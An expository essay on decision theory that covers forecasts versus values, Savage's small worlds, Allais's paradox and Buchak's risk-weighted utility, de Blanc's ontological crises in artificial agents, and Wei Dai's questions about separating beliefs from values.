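
### How good is a half-finished plan?

The reservoir operator scored a shortage at 70. A shortage is bad mainly because of its consequences. If she chose 70 because she expects the farms to recover by spring, her value judgement includes a forecast about crops.

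Philosophers distinguish final value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. In chess, a queen has only instrumental value. Players count it as worth about nine pawns because an extra queen usually wins the game.

Savage thought that most supposed outcomes in practical decisions are uncertain in this way. His example is Jones, who can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Jones can't be sure how much he would enjoy each option, although the choice looks like one among three sure enjoyments. The convertible is a good buy only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a bad buy if illness in the family is about to leave him short of money.

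Suppose a car buyer values a convertible at 90 if he goes on holiday and 50 if he doesn't, and a sedan at 65 either way. If the chance of the holiday is 50%, the convertible has an expected value of 70 and he buys it. If the chance drops to 30%, its expected value is 62 and he buys the sedan, although his tastes haven't changed. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world and the complete problem, in which a person decides how to live, the grand world, and he wrote that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act."

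If Jones bet on the weather with the convertible as the prize, he would appear to think a warm summer more likely than he does, because he values the car more in warm weather. The downhearted husband's bets did not accurately reflect his forecast for the same reason.

Nobody can follow every consequence to its end, so people have to stop somewhere and score the situation they have reached. Engineers do the same when they train a critic to rate unfinished plans. Scoring at that point does little harm as long as people know which scores depend on forecasts, which they can check by asking whether a new fact would change the score. If the operator would lower her score of 70 after hearing that the price of seed had doubled, part of that score is a forecast, and an agronomist could make that forecast better than she can.

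Shafer argues in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument comparing their problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing. It is probably least convincing when an outcome is valuable mainly for what it leads to, since a gambler knows what he has won as soon as the dice stop.

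### Allais's gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people seem to do something other than average the scores of separate outcomes. We can present his gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, of which the player draws one:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
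| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Several studies found that most people choose A over B, and D over C. But A differs from B only on the first 11 tickets, and C differs from D in the same way. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A over B requires 0.11 × U($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and choosing D over C requires it to be less than 0.10 × U($5 million), so no utility function allows both choices.

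One reply is to include what the person turned down in the description of an outcome. Drawing ticket 1 is worse after turning down a certain million than after turning down a small chance of one. Suppose $1 million scores 100, $5 million scores 150 and an ordinary "nothing" scores 0, but "nothing, when I could have had a million for certain" scores −500. Then A beats B by 100 to 99, D beats C by 15 to 11, and both choices fit expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson formalize this idea by extending Jeffrey's theory so that what might have happened can affect the value of what does happen. The forecaster then has to keep track of what might have happened as well as what will.

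Buchak's own theory doesn't require any disappointment. It allows a person to care about how the good and bad results of a gamble are spread out. List the possible scores from the worst, u₁, upwards, and let p₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, p₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The gamble's score is

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements that she may not get. With scores of 0, 100 and 150, the results are:

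| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 104 | 98.5 |
| C | 11 | 1.2 |
| D | 15 | 1.5 |

The risk-weighted scores match the common choices. The person still needs a forecast first and has a utility for each outcome, but now scores the whole distribution of outcomes in the second step. Changing ticket 1 from nothing to $1 million would add 2 points to B and 0.2 points to D. The gain is larger for B because the change removes its only chance of winning nothing. Under expected utility, the change would add 1 point to either.

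In Buchak's theory, r represents a third attitude, separate from belief and desire. An observer could mistake it for a pessimistic forecast, because squaring a probability has the same effect on these choices as believing that good results are less likely.

The main objection concerns choices over time. Suppose a woman with these scores prefers A to B, and then learns that her ticket is one of the first 11. B now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and scores (10/11)² × 150 = 124, so she wants to switch. If she learns instead that her ticket is one of the other 89, A and B pay the same. She prefers A now even though she knows that she will be at least as happy with B whatever she learns. A defender can answer that she should choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it, but then she must keep A even if she learns that her ticket is one of the first 11 and would rather have B.

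### When the description of the world changes

Suppose the operator has always scored the outcome "flood", and her engineers replace the old river model with one that predicts the depth and speed of the water at every point in the valley. The new model is more accurate, but it has no variable called "flood". Someone has to decide whether ankle-deep water in a field counts as a flood, and more data about the river won't settle that.

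An agent's goal may be defined in terms of its model's ontology, the set of things and states that the model describes. If the agent adopts a model with a different ontology, the goal may lose its clear meaning, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. A goal defined over the machine's sensor readings would keep its meaning, but de Blanc rejects that solution because the machine's builders care about the world and not the readings.

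He proposes translating new states into old ones. A computer searches for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations. The score of a new state is then the average score of the old states it maps to.

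De Blanc tested this on a machine whose model of its world is a corridor of four squares, later corrected to five. The machine can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and divided the new middle square about equally between two old squares. The bottom row of the table applies his map to a different goal.

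| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal De Blanc tested, the machine still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. That case was easy because the machine can detect when it gets there. With the other goal, it would head for new square 4. That is correct if the programmers wanted it next to the last square, but not if they wanted it two steps from the left end. The map preserves the models' predictions but contains no information about why anyone chose the goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it requires the machine's sensors and actions to stay the same.

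Standard decision theory offers little help. Dietrich notes that Savage's model can't handle changes in a person's concepts of states or outcomes. In his example, a planner chooses a site for a nuclear power plant on an island and fails to foresee a tsunami. The planner has no probability for the tsunami and may have no score for its results.

People often get through such changes without trouble. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid and now think it is the motion of particles, but people still want warm houses. They valued the comfort, which both theories had to account for. Designers can do the same by attaching scores to things any good model would have to predict, such as how many homes have water above the floorboards. Where that fails, the people who supplied the old scores need to look at the new states and judge them again.

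### Wei Dai's question

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why beliefs and values should be separate. The division might be common to all rational minds, or it might be a by-product of human evolution. Dai claimed only that nobody understood the matter well enough to rule out the second possibility. He was partly concerned with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would replace people's false beliefs with true ones but treat their values with much more respect, which would require the AI to distinguish beliefs from values.

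Vladimir Nesov pointed out that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. The first is the original probability function. The second comes from shifting the utilities so that they are all positive, multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility, and rescaling the products to add up to 1. The ratio of the second function to the first then measures how welcome any piece of news would be. Blending the two functions produces rival accounts like those of the woman who was waiting to hear about her promotion.

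The usual pair is more practical, because a new gauge reading changes only the operator's probabilities. With Nesov's two functions she would have to revise both.

Wei Dai also described a person's choice between three boxes that fits no such pair. The first box contains an apple and the second an orange, and both are transparent and free. Taking the third box costs a penny, and she can't see inside it. Someone has already tossed a coin to decide which of the two fruits to put there.

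| Choice | If the coin put an apple in the third box | If it put an orange there |
|---|---|---|
| First box | Apple | Apple |
| Second box | Orange | Orange |
| Third box | Apple, minus a penny | Orange, minus a penny |

A person who maximises expected utility and cares only about the fruit and the penny never picks the third box. The average of the two fruits' scores can't be higher than the better score, and the box costs a penny. But Wei Dai's updateless decision theory allows her to rank whole rows of the table without asking which column is real. She may prefer an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other to the same fruit in both, enough to pay a penny in each. Dai argued that in that case we can't say she has any belief about which world is real.

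Someone who only wants a random fruit could toss the penny herself and keep it. A defender of expected utility could also give extra value to fruit from an opaque box, but Broome worried about this kind of redescription. The more serious problem is that a decision-maker who never narrows down which world is real has to consider every possible one, which no person or machine can do.

The example also removes only one part of the forecast, the probabilities of the worlds. The person still has to work out what each choice would lead to in each world. She loses the probabilities because the value of the apple in one world depends on what she gets in the other, just as the value of ticket 1 in Allais's gambles can depend on the other 99. If she valued each world's result separately and added up the values, each world would again have a weight, which could reflect either how likely she thought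 that world was or how much she cared about it.
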